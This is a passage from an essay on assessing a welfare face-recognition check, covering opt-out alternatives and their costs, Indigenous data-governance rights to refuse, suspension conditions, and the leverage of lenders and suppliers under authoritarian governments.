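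| The company profits from the photographs | Yes, if it had no lawful reason to reuse them | Yes | Yes, as a gain in its power |
| Police search the photographs for protesters | Yes, if the courts are independent | No | Yes, even if a law permits it |
| A people never agreed to the collection | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |

An assessor who asked only the resistance questions would overlook the bus fares, which may be what a claimant minds most. One who asked only the rights and economic questions might approve an accurate system with refunds and an appeals office that the police could misuse two years later. A combined tool is therefore worth the extra pages. Most of the questions are short, and the ministry already has the figures for many of them.

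### Whether the tool should let people refuse

The Māori Data Governance Model includes the principle that nobody should have to give up data to obtain a necessary service. Kukutai and colleagues can hardly mean this literally, because a ministry cannot pay a benefit without knowing who should receive it. A reasonable interpretation is that people should not have to give up more data than the service requires. By that standard, a compulsory face check fails if a clerk can check an identity card instead.

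Claimants should therefore be able to choose a different method. In 2022 the American tax authority planned to require people to pass a private company's face check before using their online accounts. After protests, it offered a live video interview without face recognition. In the welfare example, if 50,000 claimants a month chose to see a clerk and each visit cost $2, the ministry would spend $100,000 a month, about a third of its savings. Impostors could also choose the clerk, but appearing in person is riskier than holding a photograph up to a phone.

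Leslie and colleagues report that some participants in the project's pilots considered opting out to be resistance, while others thought it held back society as a whole. This objection to opting out is fairly strong for contact tracing, where one person's refusal may lead to someone else being infected. It is weak for the face check, because a claimant who goes to a clerk instead harms nobody.

Individual refusal is still not enough. If 950,000 people accept the face check, the police have nearly as large a collection to search as before, and may take a special interest in the 50,000 who declined. The harm comes from the system as a whole, so somebody must be able to refuse all of it. Before anyone signs a contract, assessors should first ask whether the ministry should build the system at all, and they must be free to answer "no". A body outside the ministry should make the decision, because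 officials who have promised savings will find it hard to recommend giving them up.

The right to stop should continue after the launch. The iwi leaders' framework provides for leaving a system if prejudice emerges, and an assessor could turn this into fixed conditions. For example, the ministry would have to suspend the check if the software wrongly rejected more than 1 per cent of any group, or if the police searched the photographs without a judge's order. To make suspension realistic, the ministry would have to keep its offices open and avoid a contract it could not afford to end.

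West lists a right to refuse certain uses of data among the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's twelve rights, which are meant for peoples as well as individuals. If an Indigenous people's institutions reject the face check, members who find it convenient may object. A fair compromise would let the people as a whole set the default. After such a rejection, members would see a clerk unless they personally chose the phone, and the ministry could not keep their photographs in either case.

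In an authoritarian country, an official who ticked "do not build" might lose his job, and a claimant who organised a boycott might face worse. The supplier and the lender would then have to answer the same question. A foreign company can refuse to sell a face check that is connected to the police, although the government may find a less scrupulous seller. A development bank has more influence, because it can require an independent appeal and a ban on police searches as conditions of the loan, and withhold later instalments if the government breaks them.
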